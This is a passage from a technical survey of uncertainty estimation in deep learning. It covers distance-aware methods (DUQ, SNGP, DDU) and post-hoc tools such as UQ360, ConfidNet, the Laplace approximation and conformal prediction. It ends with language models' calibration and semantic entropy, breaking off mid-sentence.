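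The training loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L = -\sum_c \bigl[y_c \log K_c + (1 - y_c)\log(1 - K_c)\bigr]$$

DUQ's training loss pulls the features of each image towards the centre for its class and pushes them away from the other centres. Each centre is a slowly updated average of the features of its class. Researchers had tried RBF outputs in the 1990s but found them hard to train, partly because the centres were unstable. With slow updates and the new loss, DUQ classified photographs of clothing as accurately as a softmax network, at 92.4%.

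### Feature collapse

Distance between features is informative only if unfamiliar inputs get unfamiliar features, and ordinary training does not ensure this. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give an example with two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both normally close to zero, and a label that depends only on the sign of $x_1$. The most accurate classifier ignores $x_2$, so it treats the input (1, 1000) like (1, 0), even though (1, 1000) is far from anything in the training data. A doctor would want to know about the 1000 if the measurements were medical, but ignoring $x_2$ is correct if it is the temperature on a distant planet, and one cannot tell from the training data which case applies.

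When a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, researchers speak of feature collapse. To prevent it, they try to make the features $h(x)$ roughly preserve distances:

$$L_1 \|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2 \|x - x'\|$$

The lower bound keeps the features of different inputs apart. The upper bound stops small, irrelevant changes in the input from moving the features far, which would harm accuracy on new images.

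DUQ encourages both properties with a penalty on the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input:

$$\lambda\left(\Bigl\|\nabla_x \sum_c K_c\Bigr\|^2 - 1\right)^2$$

The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1 and grows when the output responds too strongly or too weakly. In a two-dimensional test, a version that penalized only overly strong responses left areas of high certainty far from the data. The table shows the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images.

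| Signal | Trained on clothing, tested with digits | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested with house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| DUQ without penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ with penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |

On CIFAR-10, DUQ without the penalty did worse than plain softmax, so using a distance was not enough. The penalty lowered accuracy there from 94.2% to 93.2%. It also made training about as slow as training an ensemble of five networks, though prediction took only 25% longer than with a single softmax network. The 2020 paper describes its explanation of the penalty as speculative. The penalty controls sensitivity in only one direction at each point, so collapse is still mathematically possible in the others.

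*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows collapse in a different kind of model, which puts a Gaussian process (explained below) on top of a deep network. Without a distance constraint, one such model classified 93.6% of its own test images correctly but separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.498. With the constraint, the AUROC was 0.959. The two versions also used different network designs, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference.

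### A Gaussian process as the output layer

An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between classes, not on how far it lies from the data. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, derive what a classifier should do instead. Since training says nothing about the labels of unfamiliar inputs, they look for the prediction that limits the worst possible loss. With $q(x)$ for the probability that $x$ comes from the familiar domain, and $K$ classes, the answer for the Brier score and several other losses is

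$$p(y \mid x) = q(x)\, p_{\text{familiar}}(y \mid x) + \bigl(1 - q(x)\bigr)\frac{1}{K}.$$

A ten-class network might give "cat" a probability of 0.95 assuming the image is familiar, when the chance that the image is familiar is only 0.6. If an unfamiliar image is equally likely to belong to any of the ten classes, the confidence in "cat" should be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.61.

Their method, the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), approximates this behaviour with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. With their choice of kernel, for example, the variance at distance $d$ from a single exact observation is $1 - e^{-d^2}$, which is 0 at the observation, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. SNGP changes a standard network as follows.

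1. After each training step, the software estimates how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector (its spectral norm) and scales the matrix down if the value exceeds a chosen limit. This is spectral normalisation.
2. In place of the usual last layer, the network applies 1,024 fixed random cosine functions to the features and learns one weight per function and class. This approximates a Gaussian process, which would be too expensive to compute exactly.
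3. During the last pass through the training data, the software computes how precisely the data determine these weights.
4. For a new image, each logit gets a mean and a variance. The software averages the softmax over this range of logits, so a larger variance pulls the probabilities closer together.

Spectral normalisation preserves distances only in residual networks, whose blocks add a correction to their input, $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If $g$ changes by at most half as much as $x$ does, the block's output changes by between 0.5 and 1.5 times as much as its input, so no single block can merge two different inputs. But the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. After ten such blocks, the lower bound is $0.5^{10}$, or about a thousandth of the original distance. In a 2021 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues also point out that SNGP normalised only the convolutions, while the batch normalisation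 layers of trained networks could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12.

The table gives Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. The CIFAR-100 column shows how well each signal separated those unfamiliar photographs from CIFAR-10, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | ECE, ordinary images (points) | ECE, corrupted images (points) | Detecting CIFAR-100 | Milliseconds per image |
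|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 2.3 | 15.3 | 0.835 | 3.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 1.0 | 8.7 | 0.888 | 38.1 |
| DUQ | 3.4 | 18.3 | 0.854 | 8.7 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 2.5 | 17.8 | 0.859 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian process only | 2.9 | 17.5 | 0.887 | 5.6 |
| SNGP | 1.8 | 9.0 | 0.905 | 6.3 |

Neither component improved calibration on its own, but together they brought the calibration error on corrupted images close to the ensemble's in about a sixth of the time. The ensemble was more accurate on those images, at 77.9% compared with 74.6%. In a text test, where a chatbot has to recognise requests for 150 services and decline others, SNGP's ECE was 1.4 points, compared with 1.3 for the ensemble and 2.4 for the ordinary network.

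A weakness of the random cosine functions is that every training example adds to the precision of the same 1,024 weights per class, so the variance can only fall as data accumulate, even for inputs unlike any of the training examples. In a one-dimensional example from a 2021 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues, SNGP's uncertainty in a gap between the data was suitably high after 1,000 training points, but after a million it was as low as where there were data. Their method, Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE), avoids this by summarising the training set with a small number of representative points. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, a 2022 account of SNGP, says that the goal was a simple, practical baseline, not another way of approximating an exact Gaussian process.

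### A density fitted after training

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether the special output layers were necessary at all. Their method, DDU, keeps the softmax and uses only spectral normalisation and residual connections during training. Afterwards, the developer passes the training images through the network once more and fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the features of each class. For a new image with features $z$, the density is

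$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the training data, and $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the mean and covariance of its features. A low density indicates model ignorance, and the entropy of the softmax measures data noise. DDU is therefore partly intrinsic and partly post-hoc, since the constraint belongs to training but the density does not.

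DUQ has no such separation. An image halfway between a 3 and an 8 may lie far from both centres, and DUQ then cannot distinguish it from an image of a shoe. To test DDU on this problem, Mukhoti and colleagues added ambiguous digits to MNIST and used images of clothing as the unfamiliar data. Softmax entropy was high for ambiguous digits but unpredictable for clothing. Density separated clothing from digits in the network with residual connections and spectral normalisation, but the densities overlapped in two older designs without them. Density did not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones, so a developer needs both signals.

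Density also rose when the training set grew, as it should if low density indicates ignorance. Softmax entropy stayed about the same, and evidential networks' estimates of ignorance had also stayed almost constant. Chemists similarly use distances from the training data to decide when to retrain a model.

The next table shows the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs.

| Signal | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
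|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five (entropy) | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU matched the ensemble with a single network. DUQ had beaten plain softmax on house numbers in its inventors' tests, but it did worse than softmax on all three datasets in this comparison. For networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with TinyImageNet, SNGP also did worse than plain softmax, scoring 0.789 to softmax's 0.815, while DDU scored 0.831. The ranking of these methods depended on the data and on who ran the comparison, and each team's method did well in its own tests.

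### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

A network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly, so detecting unfamiliar images does not isolate its errors. Suppose fog obscures the road in 100 photographs and the network still classifies 80 correctly. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would flag all 100, but someone who can check only 20 needs to know which 20 the network misclassified.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested distance-based signals on this second task. They applied 15 corruptions at five levels of severity to CIFAR images and to street scenes, in which the network labels every pixel. They also used the driving simulator CARLA, training networks on midday scenes and testing them on scenes with progressively lower sun and heavier rain. Most of these signals are not probabilities, so the researchers measured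 ranking ability, although they describe their subject as calibration. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions.

| Signal | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Street scenes, corrupted | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
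| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | – |
| DDU (density) | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU did worst in every column, and in simulated driving it was worse than guessing. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP was the only method of this kind that consistently beat softmax entropy, although it was marginally below softmax entropy in their figures for simulated driving. They attribute SNGP's better results to its use of the predicted probabilities. A density depends only on where the features lie, and much of the information in features is irrelevant to whether the answer is right. They advise against relying only on distances or densities when the signal has to track errors.

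Two details of the test weaken its evidence against DDU. For street scenes and simulated driving, Postels and colleagues fitted a separate density at each position in the image. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021), which adapts DDU to this task, fits one distribution per class across all pixels. That difference may explain part of the poor driving result, but it cannot explain the CIFAR results. The test also used the density alone, whereas DDU's inventors intended it to work alongside the softmax. For example, a developer could use the density to refer unfamiliar images and the softmax value to rank the rest.

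Postels and colleagues also varied how strongly training enforced the distance constraint. If the constraint worked as intended, enforcing it more strongly should have improved the certainty signal, but they found no clear relationship for DUQ, SNGP or DDU. They suspect the problem is the choice of distance. These methods try to preserve differences between pixel values, which are a poor measure of how similar two photographs are. For example, moving a cat a few pixels to the left can change more pixel values than replacing its face.

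### Training problems and later versions

DUQ did not scale well to larger tasks. In tests by Postels and colleagues, it failed to train on CIFAR-100 and on street scenes. They blamed unstable class centres for the CIFAR-100 failure. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports similar trouble on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and attributes it to the gradient penalty. Replacing the penalty with spectral normalisation and choosing the settings carefully made training possible, but DDU was still more stable. With house numbers as the unfamiliar data, DUQ had an AUROC of 0.887 with a spread of 0.063, compared with 0.896 and 0.016 for DDU.

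*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces DUQ's gradient penalty, which gives only a weak guarantee, with a network whose construction ensures both distance bounds. The network therefore preserves distances between inputs, but distance between pixels may not be the right one to preserve.

The original methods are still used as baselines. *probly* (2026), a software toolkit for uncertainty methods, includes both DUQ and DDU. Its version of DUQ keeps the gradient penalty and uses the same length scale (0.1) and penalty weight (0.5) as the 2020 CIFAR-10 experiments. It reports a single overall uncertainty and does not separate noise in the data from the model's lack of knowledge.

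Gillis and Trappenberg consider single-pass methods attractive when a system has to respond quickly, but cite Postels and colleagues' warning that the methods' reliability depends on network design and training choices. They add that these methods cannot represent uncertainty between several distinct explanations of the same data. An ensemble can reveal this uncertainty when its members disagree, whereas DUQ, SNGP and DDU all measure distance in the features of one network. If that network has learned to ignore the detail that makes an input unusual, the input will still appear close to the training data.

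## Certainty estimates added after training: IBM's UQ360 toolkit and later tools

Only developers who control the training can use evidential and distance-based networks. Many developers work with a finished network, perhaps one bought from a supplier, and need a certainty signal they can add to it. In 2021 a team at IBM released UQ360, an open-source Python toolkit intended to make certainty estimates a routine part of development. Two later toolkits cover more methods, and their papers compare some of those methods on the same data.

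### What UQ360 contains

*Uncertainty Quantification 360* describes more than ten methods. The intrinsic ones include Bayesian networks, Gaussian processes, and quantile regression, in which a model predicts, for example, the 5th and 95th percentiles of a quantity instead of a single value. The extrinsic ones include meta-models, which are second models that evaluate the first, and corrections to existing confidences, such as temperature scaling. Some meta-models estimate a model's accuracy on a batch of unlabelled data, so a developer can notice a drop in accuracy before anyone has checked the answers. The paper groups the infinitesimal jackknife with the intrinsic methods, but the toolkit's online documentation, *Algorithms*, lists it as extrinsic.

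For classifiers, UQ360 computes the ECE, the Brier score and curves of risk against the share of rejected inputs. For numerical predictions, it measures how often the true value $y_i$ falls inside the predicted interval from $l_i$ to $u_i$, and how wide the intervals are:

$$\text{interval coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(l_i \le y_i \le u_i), \qquad \text{mean width} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(u_i - l_i)$$

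A developer needs both figures, because an interval from zero to a billion dollars would cover the price of almost any house.

The paper's advice on choosing a method is general. The choice depends on the underlying model, the task (classification or regression), the data and the user's goal, and an unsuitable method may mislead users. The paper also advises developers not to show users poorly calibrated estimates at all. To communicate uncertainty, UQ360 offers a confidence score for classifiers and, for regression models, a numerical range, a drawn interval, a density curve, or a quantile dot plot, which represents a distribution as a small number of equally likely dots. The toolkit also includes guidance, based on psychology and research on human-computer interaction, for choosing among these formats.

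### Maintenance and two successors

As of May 2026, the code repository for IBM's *UQ360* still listed the library as in development. The only supported version of Python was 3.7, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2023. The repository had no published releases, and its instructions for copying the code pointed to an IBM server instead of the public repository. These are signs of neglect, though they don't prove that work has stopped.

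UQ360 follows the conventions of scikit-learn, a library used mainly for smaller, classical models. The two later toolkits, Lightning UQ Box and Torch-Uncertainty, build on PyTorch, a standard library for deep networks. Lehmann, Stewart and colleagues introduced Lightning UQ Box in a 2024 paper of the same name, and Lafage and colleagues developed Torch-Uncertainty.

| | UQ360 (2021) | Lightning UQ Box (2024) | Torch-Uncertainty (2025) |
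|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-models | Yes | No | No |
| Laplace approximation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conformal prediction | No | Yes | Classification only |
| Evidential networks | No | Yes | Yes |
| SNGP | No | Yes | No |
| Comparison of methods in the paper | No | Storms and solar power | Photographs, driving scenes, text and others |

Lafage and colleagues count 26 evaluation metrics in Torch-Uncertainty and nine in Lightning UQ Box, where none are for selective classification. Torch-Uncertainty also lets developers combine methods, for instance in an ensemble of Laplace approximations. During training it saves a separate copy of the network for each metric, because the most accurate version may not be the best calibrated.

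### A second model that predicts errors

In IBM's example of a meta-model, the first and second models train on different parts of the data, so the second learns from the mistakes the first makes on new inputs. The simplest target for the second model is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) proposed a more detailed target, the true class probability (TCP), which is the softmax value the classifier gives to the correct class.

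Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog 0.9 for "cat" and 0.08 for "dog". Its confidence is 0.9, but its true class probability (TCP) is 0.08. A TCP above 1/2 means the prediction is correct, since no other class can have as much. With $K$ classes, a TCP below 1/$K$ means the prediction is wrong, since some other class must then be above the average of 1/$K$. Values in between are ambiguous. With ten classes, a TCP of 0.4 could belong to the top class or to a runner-up behind a class at 0.5. On CIFAR-10, Corbière and colleagues found that the TCPs of correct and wrong predictions overlapped very little.

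That separation cannot be used directly as a signal, because computing the TCP requires the correct answer. A second network, ConfidNet, therefore learns to estimate the TCP.

1. The developer trains the classifier as usual and freezes it.
2. For every labelled training image, the software records the TCP.
3. ConfidNet, a stack of five layers on top of the classifier's last features, learns to output a number close to the TCP. The loss is the squared difference.
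4. The developer copies the layers that compute the features and trains this copy further with ConfidNet. The original layers stay frozen, so the predictions do not change.
5. For a new image, the classifier supplies the label and ConfidNet supplies the certainty signal.

Corbière's thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), suggests that the TCP works better than right-or-wrong labels, especially when errors are rare, because it contains more detail. A classifier that is right on 99% of 50,000 training images provides only 500 examples of failure, but the TCP can also distinguish a narrow success from a clear one.

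Corbière and colleagues tested ConfidNet on handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and road scenes. They report that it beat the softmax value, Monte Carlo dropout and Trust Score in every setting, by the largest margins on small networks and datasets. Trust Score compares an input's distance from the predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class. Their preferred measure was the area under the precision-recall curve for finding errors. A random signal scores roughly the error rate on this measure. For a small network on handwritten digits, ConfidNet scored higher than softmax (0.377), dropout (0.382) and Trust Score (0.522).

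The softmax value's AUROC in the same test was 0.971, much higher than 0.377. The two measures differ because errors were rare. If 100 of 10,000 predictions are wrong, and a signal flags all of them along with 3% of the correct ones, its AUROC is at least 0.97, but about three out of four flags are false alarms.

ConfidNet did not have an advantage in every case in the later comparison by Jaeger and colleagues. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) also uses the signal during development, to help a network adapt to unlabeled images from a new setting. The network trains on its own predictions for those images, and an estimate of the TCP helps select the predictions that are probably right.

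### The Laplace approximation

Training ends with one set of weights, but slightly different weights would fit the data almost as well. The Laplace approximation estimates how far the weights could move without making the fit much worse, and how much each prediction would then change. It approximates the Bayesian average described earlier without training the network further.

1. The starting point is the trained weights $w^*$, where the training loss $L$ (the summed log loss plus the penalty on large weights) is at a minimum.
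2. The software computes the curvature of the loss there, a matrix $H$. Near the minimum, $L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^\top H\,(w - w^*)$.
3. The plausibility of a set of weights is proportional to $e^{-L(w)}$, so this formula gives a Gaussian distribution with mean $w^*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. It is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where the loss is flat.
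4. For a new input, the software computes the gradient $g$, which measures how strongly the logit responds to each weight. The variance of the logit is then $v = g^\top H^{-1} g$.
5. The software averages the predicted probabilities over this spread. With two classes and a single logit $z$, a standard approximation is

$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|z|/\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}}.$$

The classifier from the earlier example takes two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, but only the first matters, and the second was always close to zero in training. If its weights are 2 and 0, with variances of 1 and 4 and no correlation, the variance of the logit is $x_1^2 + 4x_2^2$.

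| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Ordinary confidence | Variance of the logit | Confidence after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | 1 | 0.84 |
| (10, 0) | Over 0.9999 | 100 | 0.96 |
| (1, 1000) | 0.88 | 4,000,001 | 0.50 |

As $x_1$ grows, the ordinary confidence approaches 1, but the averaged confidence stays below 0.961. Hein and colleagues proved that the ordinary confidence behaves this way for ReLU networks in general. In the last row, the strange value of 1000 has no effect on the ordinary confidence, which is 0.88. The Laplace approximation lowers this to 0.50 because the training data never determined the weight for $x_2$. That weight's variance of 4 comes almost entirely from the penalty on large weights, and a developer who chose a stronger penalty would get a smaller variance.

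The full calculation is impractical for large networks. With a million weights, $H$ has a trillion entries, so software has to simplify it. A common simplification is to treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. For 512 features and one output, the matrix then has 513 rows and columns. Another limitation is that, unlike an ensemble, the Gaussian covers only the neighbourhood of one solution.

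### Split conformal prediction

The Laplace approximation changes the confidence but does not guarantee that the new value is accurate. Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often such sets contain the right one. In the split version, the developer sets aside labelled examples that were not used in training. With 99 such examples and a target of at most 10% misses, the procedure has four steps.

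1. For each of the 99 examples, the software computes a score, such as 1 minus the softmax value of the correct class. This is 1 minus the TCP, so a high score means the classifier fitted the example badly.
2. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest.
3. The threshold $q$ is the score in position $(99 + 1) \times 0.9 = 90$. In general, with $n$ examples and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the position is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
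4. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score would be at most $q$.

If $q$ is 0.7, every class with a softmax value of at least 0.3 goes into the set. An image with values of 0.88 and 0.12 gets one label, and an image with 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 gets two. An image with four classes at 0.25 each gets an empty set.

The guarantee requires the 99 examples and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. Random draws from the same population meet this condition. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, and its correct label is in the set if the rank is 90 or lower. With ties the probability can only be higher, so

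$$P\bigl(\text{the set for the new input contains the right label}\bigr) \ge 0.9.$$

This holds for any classifier, however poor, because the proof uses only the order of the scores. A poor classifier simply gets larger sets.

The 90% is an average over both the new input and the choice of the 99 examples. It does not mean that each individual set has a 90% chance of containing the right label, or that sets with one label are right 90% of the time. If 80% of patients have ordinary scans and 20% have unusual ones, the sets could contain the right label for all of the ordinary scans and only half of the unusual ones, and the average would still be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The long-run coverage also varies with the examples drawn. If there are no ties, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 99 examples and about 1 point with 999.

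Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. A tutorial in Torch-Uncertainty, which Lafage and colleagues describe, builds prediction sets for a CIFAR-10 classifier and then applies them to house numbers. No CIFAR-10 label is correct for a house number, so even a set with all ten labels would not include the right answer.

Conformal prediction can also adjust numerical intervals. Suppose a network predicts an interval of 90 to 110. The score is how far the true value falls outside the interval, so a true value of 115 scores 5, and values inside get a negative score. If $q$ is 5, the software extends every interval by 5 at both ends, and this one becomes 85 to 115. Lehmann and colleagues demonstrate this adjustment on estimates of a storm's wind speed over time. The share of true values inside the intervals rose from 0.73 to 0.97, and the intervals became wider. However, successive images of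 one storm are not random draws from the calibration data, so the guarantee does not apply to a single storm.

### Results from the toolkits' papers

Lehmann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks to estimate wind speed from satellite images of storms, on two datasets with 64,500 and 53,000 training images. They withheld predictions whose uncertainty exceeded the 80th percentile on separate validation data, a threshold that would refer about a fifth of similar images to an expert. The table shows the root-mean-square error over all images, how much that error fell after referral, and a calibration error, which is the average gap between stated and observed frequencies.

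| Method | Typhoons: error | Reduction | Calibration error | Cyclones: error | Reduction | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 9.64 | 0 | – | 10.50 | 0 | – |
| Laplace approximation | 9.64 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 10.53 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 9.77 | 1.03 | 0.10 | 10.23 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Quantile regression | 9.54 | 1.03 | 0.05 | 10.95 | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| Quantile regression, conformal | 9.54 | 1.03 | 0.10 | 10.95 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
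| Evidential regression | 9.59 | 1.07 | 0.30 | 10.14 | 1.17 | 0.35 |
| Deep ensemble | 9.10 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 9.69 | 1.79 | 0.08 |
| SNGP | 9.33 | −0.05 | 0.36 | 12.01 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

The Laplace approximation left the predictions almost unchanged, as a post-hoc method should, but its certainty signal was less useful for referral than those from dropout or an ensemble. It was among the best-calibrated methods on typhoons but among the worst on cyclones, so a developer could not have relied on the typhoon result when moving to the cyclone data.

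The conformal step had no effect on referral, because adding the same amount to every interval does not change their order by width. It increased the calibration error on both datasets, probably in large part because this measure averages over many levels of coverage, whereas the conformal guarantee applies to only one.

Evidential regression ranked its errors well but was badly calibrated, even with a modified loss. According to its theory guide, *Lightning UQ Box* also estimates ignorance as $1/\sqrt{\nu}$, the correction that Meinert and colleagues recommended.

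The ranking of methods changed again when Lehmann and colleagues looked at each category of storm strength separately. In a second task, where networks estimated the output of rooftop solar panels from photographs of the sky, uncertainty and error had a correlation above 0.45 for every method, on both sunny and cloudy days.

Lafage and colleagues found mixed results for other post-hoc methods, but did not test the Laplace approximation or conformal prediction. They trained vision transformers on ImageNet and measured the share of images each method could classify with an error rate of 5%. This was 64.2% for a single network, with or without temperature scaling, and 67.6% for an ensemble of three. Temperature scaling reduced the ensemble's ECE from 0.03 to 0.01 (apparently fractions, although the paper labels them percentages). But it also made the ensemble slightly worse at detecting images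 from datasets very different from ImageNet, lowering the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.912.

Test-time augmentation, which combines predictions for altered copies of an image, lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 75.1% and raised the error rate on the most certain 80% of images from 9.8% to 25.4%. On simulated driving scenes, Monte Carlo dropout raised the error rate at the same coverage from 1.2% to 1.7% of pixels, while an ensemble lowered it to 0.9%. Dropout did improve the detection of unfamiliar objects in these scenes, raising the AUROC from 0.813 to 0.832.

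### Access, data, cost and lost information

The practical case for a post-hoc signal depends on what the developer has besides the network.

| Signal | Access to the first model | Labelled data | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box meta-model | Inputs and outputs | A separate set | Training and running a second model |
| ConfidNet | Internal features and layers | The training set | Training new layers and a copy of the old ones, and running both |
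| Laplace approximation | Weights and gradients | The training set | Computing the curvature once, then a variance per prediction |
| Split conformal prediction | Outputs | A separate set | Sorting the scores once |
| Evidential network or SNGP | Control of training | The training set | Little beyond ordinary training |
| Deep ensemble | Control of training | The training set | Training and running several networks |

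Split conformal prediction is the easiest method to add to a commercial model that provides class probabilities. It needs a separate labelled set from the population in which the model will be used, which can be expensive in medicine because experts have to provide the labels. The Laplace approximation needs no separate set in principle, but it does need the model's weights and training data, and a supplier may be unwilling to share them.

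A post-hoc signal also cannot recover information that is missing from its input. If two images produce the same softmax values, temperature scaling gives them the same confidence, and split conformal prediction, with the score used above, gives them the same set. If two images have the same features going into the last layer, a Laplace approximation limited to that layer cannot distinguish them. Distance-based networks try to prevent this problem, called feature collapse, during training.

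Some post-hoc methods avoid this limit by returning to the original input. A black-box meta-model can use it directly, and Corbière and colleagues' copied layers can learn to keep details that the classifier drops. But both have to learn from examples which details are associated with errors. In the example with two measurements, $x_2$ was always close to zero in training, so a second model would not have learned to treat a value of 1000 as a warning. The full Laplace approximation did detect this value, because the calculation includes the weights that act directly on the input, but it is also the least practical version for large networks.

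## Language models' certainty about their own answers

A large language model is a deep network trained to continue text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step a softmax gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An answer thus comes with probabilities without extra computation, as an image classifier's label does. But a language model can word the same answer in many ways, so its probability for that answer is split among the wordings, whereas a classifier has only one label for "cat".

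### Wording and meaning

The probability of an answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, x)$$

An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of 0.35. An answer of twenty such tokens has a probability of 0.12, although it may be just as true. Researchers often correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9 per token in both cases. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, report some practical success with this correction but see little theoretical justification for it.

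Even with length correction, a model can seem uncertain because it splits probability among paraphrases of the same answer. Suppose a model that is asked who wrote *Middlemarch* gives "George Eliot" a probability of 0.4, "It was George Eliot" 0.3, "Mary Ann Evans" (Eliot's real name) 0.2 and "Jane Austen" 0.1. The first three answers all name the right author, who therefore gets a total probability of 0.9. The entropy is 1.28 nats over the four wordings but only 0.33 nats over the two authors (a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). A system that withheld answers with high entropy over wordings might reject this one because the right answer can be phrased in several ways.

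Even a probability of 0.9 reflects what the model learned from text, which may be wrong. If most of that text repeats a misconception, the model assigns the misconception a high probability.

### Answer options and self-evaluation

The simplest way to remove the ambiguity of wording is to list the possible answers and label them with letters. Each answer then corresponds to one token, whose probability can serve as the model's confidence in that answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

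It got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. A model can rank the listed options by comparing them with each other, but to choose "none of the above" it must judge whether any of them is right. Image classifiers that have to divide their probability among known classes have the same difficulty with images from unknown classes.

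For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model evaluate its own answer, a signal they call P(True).

1. The model answers the question.
2. The software puts the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt, which asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The probability of "(A)" is the certainty signal.

Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5. With examples, answers that scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than answers overall. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them helped further on short questions, but less on programming and mathematics. The models also judged their own answers less accurately than those of smaller models, possibly because a model tends to rate its own errors as plausible.

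Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly, a signal they call P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the training target. Like the image classifiers' signals, P(IK) was least useful on unfamiliar inputs. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions, 0.606 on a passage-completion test and 0.624 on school mathematics. Adding other tasks to the training, including passage completion, raised the passage-completion AUROC to 0.853.

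### Confidence stated in words

A model can also state its confidence in its answer, as a number such as "80%" or a word such as "probably". Users can get this signal even from a commercial model that hides its token probabilities. But the model generates the number in the same way as the rest of the text, and ordinary training does little to make the number match the model's accuracy. Readers may also interpret a word such as "probably" differently.

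*Are language models good at making predictions*, a forum post, found that GPT-4's probabilities for future events were too extreme in both directions. Events that GPT-4 rated 80% likely happened about 60–75% of the time, and those it rated 20% likely happened about 35–40% of the time.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the method, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it into a detector for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next.

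1. The software asks the model the same question ten times and varies only the random choice of tokens.
2. A language model compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. The software computes the entropy over the groups.

The simplest version needs only the number of answers $n_c$ in each group $c$ and the total $M$:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c \frac{n_c}{M} \ln \frac{n_c}{M}$$

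If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the semantic entropy is

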